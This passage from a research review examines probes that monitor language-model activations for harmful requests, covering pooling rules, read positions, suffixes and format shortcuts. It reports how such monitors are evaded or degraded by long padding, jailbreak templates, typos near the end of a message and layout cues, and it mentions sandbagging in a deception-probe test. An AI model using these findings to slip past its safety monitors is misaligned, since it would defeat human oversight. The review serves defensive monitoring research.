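The rolling-window probe is the clearest success because it did well on long prompts after training only on short text. Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments. It had a lower overall weighted error than the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of simulated repeats of the selection process, but was indistinguishable from AlphaEvolve's design.

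AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final design computes several learned features for each token, takes the highest and lowest value of each feature over the whole prompt, and combines these values with learned weights. An earlier design was essentially a MultiMax probe with an extra weighting of its heads.

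Kramár and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's probes as trained only on short prompts. That is true of the probes' weights, but the error that guided the search for designs included some results on long prompts. The search could therefore favour designs that happened to work on those prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that a design will carry over from short prompts to long ones.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also reduced its misses on long attacks, to 1.34%. Its formula therefore didn't prevent it from detecting them, and with the right examples it can apparently learn to favour harmful tokens strongly enough. This training cost 22 times as much, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory and have to be moved in and out. The probe's overall weighted error was 2.38%, compared with 2.53% for AlphaEvolve's design and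 2.64% for the rolling window.

The ranking also depends on the threshold. In a second analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of their former weight, which favours higher thresholds. The mean and attention probes still did badly, missing 100% and 92.21% of the long attacks. But misses rose from 3.03% to 9.96% for the rolling window and from 4.76% to 30.30% for the AlphaEvolve probe. For the 20-head MultiMax probe, false alarms on long prompts fell from 82.14% to 23.40%, while misses rose only from zero to 0.87%. Many of its false alarms therefore came from a threshold chosen on short prompts, though a rate of 23.40% would still be unusable.

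A similar trade-off appeared in multi-turn conversations without any added repositories. In the attacks, a synthetic user starts with harmless or ambiguous security questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations develop similarly but never turn malicious.

| Probe | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
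| Linear, exponential moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 2.70% | 70.49% |
| Rolling window with attention | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 32.05% | 6.56% |

No probe did well on both long prompts and multi-turn attacks. The rolling window nearly solved the long-prompt problem but still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. A conversation about security contains suspicious words throughout, so a high score at one point is weak evidence that the user has asked for something harmful. Training the attention probe on long prompts didn't help much either, as it still missed 29.34% of these attacks. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they correspond to counts out of only 61 conversations.

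### Adding text to the same request

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested dilution more directly by adding harmless sentences to harmful requests. They used a harmfulness probe that averages over the prompt. Their main test model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information from token to token through a running state instead of attention. With the original threshold, the probe flagged fewer requests as the harmless text grew, until it missed most of them.

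Padding can lower the mean only as far as the average score of the added text, which is −1 in the earlier example. In Bosco and Srinivasan's data, this floor was well above the scores of ordinary harmless prompts. When they lowered the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught every padded request they tried. The probe had therefore missed padded requests because the threshold was too high, and it could still separate them from harmless prompts.

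This remedy works only if the text around a harmful request scores higher than harmless text does elsewhere. It may have done so because the sentences came after the request, so their activations could carry traces of it. The activations of text before a request can't carry such traces. Bosco and Srinivasan also point out that added text with unusually low scores could push the mean below the new threshold.

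Their second remedy is a weighted mean in which each token's weight depends on its own score, a_j = e^(τ·s_j), where τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. In the earlier example with τ = 1, a harmful token would have e^6, or about 400, times the weight of a harmless one, and the score would reach zero at about 40,000 other tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan describe the rule as immune to dilution by construction, but the limit that Veličković and colleagues proved still applies. It would hardly matter in practice, because the harmful tokens in Bosco and Srinivasan's tests scored so far above the rest. With τ = 1 and a gap of 50 points, a harmful token would have about 5 × 10^21 times the weight of a harmless one, and no prompt has that many tokens. A rule this close to a maximum should also share the maximum's weakness, so its threshold needs checking on long harmless prompts.

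### Requiring several windows to agree

A single technical term can trigger a probe that depends on its highest scores. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, give the example of a novelist who asks for a believable name for a fictional disease and mentions Ebola. To address this, they average token scores over every window of 16 tokens, take the eight highest windows, and train the probe on their average. The probe must then learn to score eight windows high in a harmful example and keep even the eight highest windows low in a harmless one.

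They also add a penalty when window scores vary a lot within a harmless example, with more weight on the higher-scoring windows. This discourages isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful examples too usually made the probe worse, perhaps because a harmful conversation can have several separate high-scoring passages.

These probes detect conversations about biological and chemical weapons, and they score replies as well as prompts. He and colleagues compared them with an earlier probe that uses the same windows but gives most weight in training to the highest-scoring ones. They used the same logarithmic AUROC as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, on which chance is about 2%. For biology on Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 65.35% with the earlier probe to 78.83% with the eight-window rule, and to 82.15% with the penalty added. For chemistry it rose only from 78.93% to 81.68%, a gain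 about as large as the variation between training runs.

Eight windows worked better than four or sixteen. He and colleagues suggest that using sixteen adds weak windows that dilute the evidence, as taking the mean does, but to a lesser degree.

All eight windows that the rule uses can come from one passage, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. The 20-token request in the earlier example would score about 4.8 on its own at any prompt length, which helps the probe catch a short request in a long document. The overlap also means that one token with an extreme score can raise all 16 windows that contain it. The rule's benefit may come less from requiring several pieces of evidence than from training the probe on more of the text at once.

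In use, the probe has to work while the model is still writing, so it keeps a moving average of the window scores instead of averaging the eight highest. The conversation counts as harmful if this average ever crosses the threshold, so a long harmless conversation still has more chances to be flagged than a short one. More smoothing improved performance, which was best when the newest window had a weight of 0.1 and fell steadily at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

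He and colleagues report that long expert discussions full of technical terms remain difficult, as do questions about a video game in which the player spreads a disease. They also tested the design on a broader set of high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. It had no clear advantage on these conversations and trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points.

Their comparison also includes a version of the rolling-window attention probe from the Gemini study. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 93.41% on one biology test, where the eight-window probe scored 96.00%. On another test, made up of harmful and harmless conversations about biology, it scored 19.58% and the eight-window probe scored 68.29%. A pooling rule that handles long code well may still do badly when the harmless text is on a similar subject to the attacks.

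### Pooling matters in short texts too

In related detectors, the best rule depends on the task as well as the length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares detectors of hallucinations, or false statements in a model's answers. On the model Mistral-Nemo, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 AUROC points when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. The larger gap is consistent with dilution, since a false statement may take up only a few tokens of a long answer. But longer answers also contain more statements, so length was not the only difference.

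*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found a different ranking for probes that detect compliance problems in texts of at most 512 tokens. The average AUROC was 0.952 using only the last token, 0.885 using the maximum, and 0.853 using the mean over all tokens. Averaging over only the model's response raised the mean's AUROC to 0.932, so the choice of tokens to average mattered more than the averaging itself. The maximum can also fail when a probe is trained at one token position and applied at others. Doda's final-token probes scored above the threshold on at least one token in every harmless comparison prompt.

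Pooling can reverse the apparent effect of a change in format. A small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used deception probes, which are meant to distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones. The probes were trained on role-play dialogues and tested on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, some from a model that was deliberately underperforming. The experimenter scored each response in its original form and again after replacing it with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer.

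| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same replacement raised AUROC under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Both probes performed poorly, and three of the four results were below chance. The fixed sentence also removed the response's reasoning and usually shortened the response, so the layout may not be the only cause. Each rule also had a separately trained probe, so the learned weights could account for part of the difference. The result is only suggestive for harmfulness probes, but it is a reason to test a change of format separately under each pooling rule an operator might use.

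## Which token the probe reads and how added text changes it

A probe that reads a single token doesn't have to average over tokens, which can dilute the signal, or take the maximum, which a single stray token can determine. But its score depends entirely on how much information about the request has reached the token it reads.

### How a request reaches the last token

The activation at the last token starts as a vector that depends only on the token itself, and each layer adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which takes a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens. Information about a request therefore reaches the last token only if attention gives weight to the request or to later tokens that already carry that information. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, which doesn't require keeping a full summary of the prompt in one place, so the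 last activation may contain less information about a request than the activations at the request's own tokens.

Added text can lower the score by drawing attention away from the request and by pushing the activation in a direction that the probe scores as harmless. As a simplified example, suppose the request contributes +3 to the score s and everything else contributes −1, so that s = 2 and σ(s) = 0.88. A wrapper, such as a jailbreak template placed around the request, might halve the request's contribution, which gives σ(s) = 0.62. Or it might leave that contribution unchanged and add −1 of its own, which gives 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe still flags the prompt in either case. If the wrapper does both, σ(s) falls to 0.38 and the probe misses the prompt.

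Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested the effect of added text by appending up to 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts. Their detector measures how far the last token's activation lies along a "harm direction" at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then classifies the prompt from the shape of the sequence of measurements. The detector's F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms, dropped from 86.3 with no added tokens to 85.0 with 50 and 81.5 with 200.

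This drop is larger than it looks, because a version of the detector that used random directions already had an F1 of 77.2 on unpadded prompts. Relative to that baseline, adding 200 tokens removed about half of the learned directions' gain. The detector also had an F1 of 80.6 when it read only the first token, whose activation can't contain anything about the words that follow. The way a prompt begins must therefore help predict its label in this dataset, and some of the detector's performance may have little to do with the request.

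### The same requests inside jailbreak templates

Jailbreak templates reduce detection far more than 200 harmless tokens do. On the three models that Doda tested, wrapping prompts in these templates lowered the detection rate of final-token probes from about 95% to between 64% and 87%. Each model received 900 wrapped prompts, and the probes had been trained only on plain prompts.

The probes caught at least 96% of the plain requests in two other public collections, so they were not failing on unfamiliar requests in general. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because the probes already flagged 23.0% to 36.0% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, and would then flag more. Small probe size does not explain the failures either. The probes reduce each activation to 64 learned measurements before classifying it, and when Doda increased that number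 to 1,024, detection rose by 5.8 points on Llama and 0.7 on Mistral but fell by 7.9 on OLMo3.

Doda concludes that the misses come from reading the probe at the final token, because the probe fired at the request itself in every miss where a text search could locate the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998 in these cases, while the score at the final token averaged 0.174. In a control with plain harmful prompts, scores stayed high to the end, and the probes caught 90% to 100% of the prompts at the final token.

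However, the same probes also fire somewhere in every XSTest prompt, so taking the maximum over tokens flagged all of these prompts as well as all the jailbreaks. On Llama, XSTest prompts had the same average highest score as the jailbreaks, 0.998, and a similarly low average at the final token, 0.229. The mid-prompt scores are therefore weak evidence that the probe detected the harm.

Doda's geometric analysis suggests that the final activations of missed jailbreaks differ from those of harmless prompts, but in a direction that the probe hardly measures. The probe's 64 measurements captured 9.0% to 12.6% of the squared length of the average difference between harmful and harmless training prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts. For a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, they would capture about 1.6%. The comparison is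 partly circular because it uses only jailbreaks that the probe scored low. The unmeasured difference could also come from the template rather than the harmful request inside it.

### Scoring the whole sequence of activations

To use more than one token without taking a maximum, Doda built a detector that considers how activations change over the user's message. It uses hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as switching between a few hidden states, each with its own typical range of values. The procedure has four steps:

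1. Reduce each token's activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which activations vary most.
2. Fit one two-state model to the sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts.
3. For a new message of T tokens, compute (log p_harmful − log p_harmless)/T, where each p is the probability density that one of the models assigns to the sequence.
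4. Flag the message if the result exceeds a threshold chosen on the plain training prompts.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught: final token | Jailbreaks caught: sequence | Final-token misses recovered | XSTest prompts flagged: final token | XSTest prompts flagged: sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
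| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence detector did better on both counts, but the comparison lacks an important control because it didn't test harmless requests inside the same templates. A detector that reacted to the template itself would also catch nearly all the jailbreaks and leave most XSTest questions unflagged.

Length is also a possible confounder, since a template always makes a prompt longer. Among XSTest prompts, longer ones tended to get higher scores on all three models, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Among the jailbreaks, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.29. Doda reasonably concludes that the score doesn't purely measure length within either group, but the table compares the two groups with each other, so length could still explain some of the difference between them. Doda leaves jailbreaks of controlled length to future work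 and presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. Because the score is an average per token, a long harmless document around the request could also dilute it.

### No single position is best

An operator who keeps a one-token probe still has to choose which token it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin compared probes that read the end-of-turn marker after the user's message with probes that read the last token of the template, just before the reply. The probes detect malicious prompts, including prompt injections, and each figure comes from a dataset not used to train the probe.

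| Dataset | Main content | Correct at end-of-turn marker | Correct at last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | plain harmful requests | 42.8% | 65.0% |
| AdvBench | plain harmful requests | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| LLMail | injections in emails | 71.4% | 29.1% |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool output | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| All 17 datasets, weighted by size | | 81.8% | 78.9% |

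Fomin prefers the end-of-turn marker, which has the better weighted average, but the last template token did better on 11 of the 17 datasets and tied on another. Its average is lower because of LLMail, which makes up almost a tenth of the prompts. Without LLMail, its average would be about one percentage point higher than the end-of-turn marker's. These results favour the last template token for a probe meant only for harmful requests.

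The difference may arise because a probe that reads just before the reply partly measures refusal. Models often refuse plain harmful requests, which would help a probe at that position. An instruction hidden in an email may sound harmless and not trigger a refusal. Fomin did not test this explanation.

### The learned direction depends on the extraction method

A probe trained at a different position can also learn a different direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted harm directions to activations from four small chat models, using either the activation at the last template token or the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt's content tokens. The two directions were on average 73° apart, even though the input text, chat template and layer were the same. Two random directions in a space this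 large would be nearly 90° apart.

Each direction nevertheless ranked prompts well on the other kind of activation, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. This is possible because a direction 73° away from the average difference between harmful and harmless activations still captures about 30% of that difference (cos 73° ≈ 0.29). That is enough to separate the two groups if activations within each group vary little along that direction.

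Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new directions to what remained. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 for last-token activations but changed by at most 0.02 for the maximum. The two probes therefore rely on largely separate signals, even though both seem to detect harm. A formatting change that affects one signal might not affect the other, so testing one probe's robustness doesn't show whether the other is robust.

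A direction can also keep a high AUROC after such a swap but detect few harmful prompts at a low false-alarm rate. In a separate test, Llorente-Saguer applied a direction from the base version of Gemma-3-1B to the chat version. AUROC was still 0.922, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the direction detected 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the chat version's own direction. All of these tests used short, cleanly formatted English prompts.

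The chat template made last-token probes more accurate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught 69.3% of harmful prompts given to the model as bare text and 90.8% when the same text was inside its template. With the template, the last token no longer depends on how the user ended the message.

A probe can also use final punctuation as a shortcut for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Every AdvBench prompt in the study ended in a full stop, but only 0.1% of the harmless Alpaca prompts did. Checking for final punctuation alone would have given an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything.

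### Typing errors near the read position

A few mistyped characters can make a one-token probe miss a malicious prompt. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on 29 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. The probe reads the end-of-turn marker at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then added small typos near the end of each test message, such as a character from a neighbouring key in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark, changing 3.3 characters on average.

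At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with the threshold reset for the altered messages. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. When a small neural network read the same token, detection fell 12.5 points, so a more flexible classifier didn't help.

A typo has a large but short-lived effect on activations. In three model families, one wrong key rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average without changing the activation's length. Some rotation is expected because the typo changes the token itself. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained.

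The angle of rotation limits how far the score can move. Rotating an activation of length R by θ moves it a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2), so a 50° rotation moves it by 0.85R. A mistyped key ten tokens before the end-of-turn marker rotated the marker's activation by only 4.7°, or 0.08R. Replacing a final question mark, right before the marker, with a slash rotated it by 26.4°, or 0.46R.

Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a blog post about the study, concludes that a typo changes the activation more than switching to an unrelated prompt does. But it compares angles measured at two positions, about 50° at the mistyped token for a typo and 34.6° at the end-of-turn marker for different prompts. At the marker, the conclusion can hold for a short message with a typo at the very end. For example, "What is the capital of Crance?" shifted the marker's activation by 44.2°.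 The conclusion doesn't hold there for a typical typo ten tokens earlier.

David and colleagues also tested probes that pool over several tokens, both on the messages with typos near the end and on messages with a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Probe | Slips near the end | Wrong key in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end-of-turn marker only | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
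| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A few errors barely affect a probe that averages over the whole message, because most tokens are unchanged. When errors occur throughout the message, too few clean tokens remain to keep the average reliable, but attention and MultiMax probes can still give more weight to the tokens that remain informative.

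### Reading after a fixed suffix

Since the effect of a slip fades with distance, David and colleagues moved the read position further from the user's text. They added the same 30-token passage to every prompt, in a system message after the user's turn, and retrained the probe to read the passage's last token. The passage is an instruction to reflect on the message above and answer fully. The system then discards the computation for the passage, so the passage doesn't affect the reply. The method added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

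With the suffix, the slips reduced detection by only 0.6 points, from 99.26% to 98.65%. Training the original probe on messages with similar slips still left a loss of 3.7 points. Distance explains only part of the improvement. When David and colleagues put the same suffix inside the user's message instead of in a system message, the remaining rotation was about twice as large.

The suffix was a less convincing fix on seven datasets held out of training. It raised detection of unaltered prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%, but slips lowered detection by 4.5 points with the suffix and by 3.5 points without it.

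### What the suffix should say

The suffix can also be a question about the prompt. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, placed a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and read the last token before the answer. On a version of GPT-4o, this detected harassment and violence better than a last-token probe without the question, especially with few training examples. They suggest that the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at the last token. Their method reformats the conversation, so it needs a separate pass through the model, which a discarded suffix avoids.

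In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested which part of such a question matters. They compared suffixes that asked for a classification with suffixes that did not, keeping the opening words the same and controlling length. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B on nine collections of malicious prompts, again holding each collection out of training. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with no suffix.

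| Suffix | Llama: AUROC | Llama: detection at 1% false alarms | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

Asking for a classification improved the ranking of prompts, even when the classes were only the letters A and B. But naming the real classes made a large difference on Llama at a low false-alarm rate. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean left Llama's AUROC almost unchanged, so extra text alone was not enough to improve it. Gains on Qwen were smaller, at most 1.2 points of AUROC, perhaps because its probe was already accurate without a suffix.

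Averages also hide cases where the same added text helps on one dataset and hurts on another. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully raised AUROC on HarmBench from 80.9% to 88.4% but lowered it from 82.8% to 63.4% on Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password. A probe can also remain weak after a large gain. With the best suffix, Llama's probe caught 42.7% of WildJailbreak prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, up from 18.0%.

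The two suffix studies found opposite effects for neutral wording. On held-out data, the request to reflect raised Llama's detection by 8.4 points in the typing-error study, while the similar instruction to read carefully lowered it by 9.1 points in the later comparison. Both probes read the same layer, but the studies used different datasets and set the threshold on different harmless prompts. A neutral suffix therefore may not improve detection on new kinds of prompts.

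Suffixes also helped probes that pool over all tokens, but their wording mattered less for these probes. On Llama, an attention probe's AUROC was 92.8% without a suffix, 94.4% with the fact about the ocean, and 95.3% with the question about malicious intent.

### What a fixed suffix standardises

With a fixed suffix, the probe reads the same token in every prompt, after the same words and at the same distance from the end of the user's message. The end-of-turn marker is also the same in every prompt, but it comes right after the user's last word, so mistakes in that word still affect it strongly. The suffix works well against differences in how messages end because it puts constant text between the message and the token the probe reads.

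An added suffix can't make the rest of the prompt constant, because its tokens still attend to everything before them, including any jailbreak template or pasted document. If a request comes before 10,000 tokens of code, a 30-token suffix moves the read position from 10,000 to 10,030 tokens away from the request. A suffix with a question about malicious intent might draw more attention back to the request, but neither suffix study tested this at controlled lengths. David and Fomin used only single-turn chat prompts and did not vary the layout. Neither study tried prompts written to counteract the suffix, such as a role-play with instructions for answering any later question about intent.

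The probe also has to be trained with the suffix in place. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's test, adding 50 harmless tokens to the end of a prompt made detection slightly worse, but in the typing-error study, adding 30 tokens improved it. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector had not been trained on padded prompts, and an attacker could choose the padding. In the typing-error study, the same text followed every prompt in both training and use, so the probe could learn how harmful and harmless requests differ when that text follows them.

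## Markdown, code blocks and fixed layouts

Few studies of harmfulness probes have varied prompt layout, so much of the evidence comes from related detectors. Adding a fixed suffix does not change any headings, lists or code in the user's message, and David and Fomin describe any extension of their results to tables or code as conjecture.

### Three meanings of "format"

Researchers use the word "format" for at least three features of a prompt. The request about the neighbour's flat shows the difference.

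| Feature | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible markup | Symbols that control how text is displayed, such as headings, list markers and code fences (the lines that open and close a block of code) | The same question as a bullet point under the heading "Question" |
| Fixed task layout | The arrangement of the whole prompt | "Which of these opens a neighbour's locked door?", followed by options A to D |
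| Instructional phrasing | The wording and grammar of the request | "Write a guide to breaking into my neighbour's flat" |

Markdown, code blocks and fixed layouts often occur together, but a probe could ignore bullet points and still react strongly to four lettered options. Evidence about one feature is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of the others. The features also differ in how much they change the request. Adding bullet points doesn't change what the user wants, but a multiple-choice layout asks the model to pick an option instead of explaining a method, so it is less clearly a pure nuisance variable.

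### How a layout comes to predict the label

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 900 of them in a jailbreak template with a heading and numbered rules, and 1,000 harmless prompts, 100 of them in the same layout. A probe that detects only the layout has an AUROC of 0.90. It flags every harmless prompt in that layout and misses every harmful request typed as plain chat. If half of each class had the layout, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, and the layout alone would not help a probe fit the training labels.

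Real training sets are often closer to the unbalanced case, because each public dataset tends to have its own format. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the same activations as the malicious-prompt probe. It was correct 89.1% of the time across 18 datasets, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Layout contributes to this accuracy, along with topic and style. For example, every prompt in the LLMail dataset has a subject line followed by a body.

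Fomin's results on emails fit this explanation. When the training data included Enron, a harmless archive of company emails, the probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in a separate test set. When Fomin left Enron out, it flagged 17.4%. The remaining email datasets were almost entirely attacks, which make up all of LLMail and 95% of BIPIA, a dataset that hides instructions in emails, code and tables. The probe flagged only 0.4% of Dolly and 2.0% of OpenOrca, two collections of ordinary instructions, when Fomin held those out. Emails also differ from instructions in content, so layout may not be the whole cause.

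Such a shortcut is hard to remove from the activations afterwards. Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets and retrained the probe. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy changed much more on individual datasets, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which hides attacks in tool output. Some of the directions that distinguish the datasets apparently also help detect attacks, so deleting them can remove useful information.

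### Benchmark questions and chat messages

The clearest test of layout used a probe for evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use), not a harmfulness probe. Its two labels are "evaluation" and "deployment". Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, so a prompt's layout almost perfectly predicts its label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a 2×2 design to separate layout from label.

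| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form text | Opening turns from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, did the rewriting. It sorted the chat messages by the kind of reasoning they needed, then turned the suitable ones into multiple-choice questions or word problems. Its instructions were to preserve the user's task and not mention testing.

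Length alone could have distinguished the benchmark questions from the chat messages, because the median question had 248 characters and the median message 113. Devbunova corrected for this with histogram matching, dividing the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drawing the same number of chat messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. The matching covered only these two groups. The rewritten messages were slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual turns were shorter.

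Devbunova then trained linear probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. The other probe learned from all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard training | Training on all four groups |
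|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual turns | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe misclassified both unfamiliar groups, labeling each according to its layout. These figures are from layer 24, but the error on rewritten messages was between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer listed in the detailed results. Tone made almost no difference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in a formal, academic style but kept them as free-form text, the standard probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation.

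The standard probe also classified every MuTual turn as deployment, which is hard to explain except by the turns' free-form layout or short length. This result doesn't depend on labeling the rewritten messages "deployment", which could be disputed because a multiple-choice question is a test no matter who sends it.

The other probe's success is harder to interpret because Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four groups it had learned from, while the standard probe was tested on two groups absent from its training. Both deployment groups also came from ShareGPT, so the other probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter. A further test supports this suspicion, since neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, both safety benchmarks, as evaluation. The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% therefore shows that balanced training can stop a probe from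 relying on layout, but not that the probe learned what an evaluation is.

Many harmfulness probes are, like Devbunova's, linear classifiers on the last token. They could also learn layout instead of harmfulness if their harmful examples come from templates and their harmless ones from chat. The error would probably be smaller, because layout separated Devbunova's two training groups almost perfectly, while training sets for harmfulness usually mix several layouts in each class.

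### A rewrite that hid the effect

In some of its rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 not only changed the layout but also filled in an "Answer:" field or added part of a solution. These leaks made the result look weaker than it was, though leaks usually make results look stronger. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with the leaked answers in place, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed them. For rewrites that also had a formal tone, the range rose from 51%–68% to 88%–91%.

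This may be because the probe reads the last token. Genuine benchmark questions stop before the answer, so filling in an answer changes the prompt at that position.

Using a language model to add Markdown, the common notation for headings and lists, could distort a test of how formatting affects a harmfulness probe. The model might soften a harmful request, add a warning or begin to answer it, and the probe's score would then change for reasons unrelated to markup. For simple markup, a short script avoids this by adding the symbols without changing any words. A new task layout requires rewriting the request, so someone has to check the results.

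### Harmful phrasing without the harm

The best-known experiment on harmfulness probes concerns phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation at the last layer of three models. Each training set combined one collection of harmful requests with harmless prompts from either Alpaca or Dolly. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

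The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on ordinary test prompts but only 8% to 37% accurate on the cleaned prompts, which are harmless but phrased like harmful ones. They wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful. The experiment did not add or remove headings, lists or code fences, so it provides evidence about phrasing, not Markdown.

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning. The table gives false-alarm rates for probes whose harmless training examples came from Alpaca.

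| Model | Source of prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

They conclude that the probes learned instructional patterns instead of harmfulness. The results support a large effect of phrasing, but two details of the method probably exaggerate it. The cleaning instructions called for replacements that sound or look like the original word, such as "book" for "bomb". The resulting sentences can be odd, and the model may still associate them with the original request. The rewording instructions given to GPT-4o called for text that flows naturally, so that step may have removed the oddness along with the phrasing.

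Many cleaned prompts were near-copies of training examples. The AdvBench percentages are consistent with a test on cleaned versions of all 520 prompts, and most of the originals had been used in training as harmful examples. A probe is more likely to flag "How to make a bread" if its training data labelled "How to make a bomb" as harmful. Harmless prompts with similar phrasing that weren't based on training examples might cause fewer false alarms.

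Phrasing may also cause probes to miss harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models with harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from those two sources, but they caught only 0.4% to 15.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would classify most of AdvBench as harmless. However, the datasets also differ in topic, and the study did not isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly, and these classified more than 99% of AdvBench as harmful, so they could recognise the harm that the probes missed.

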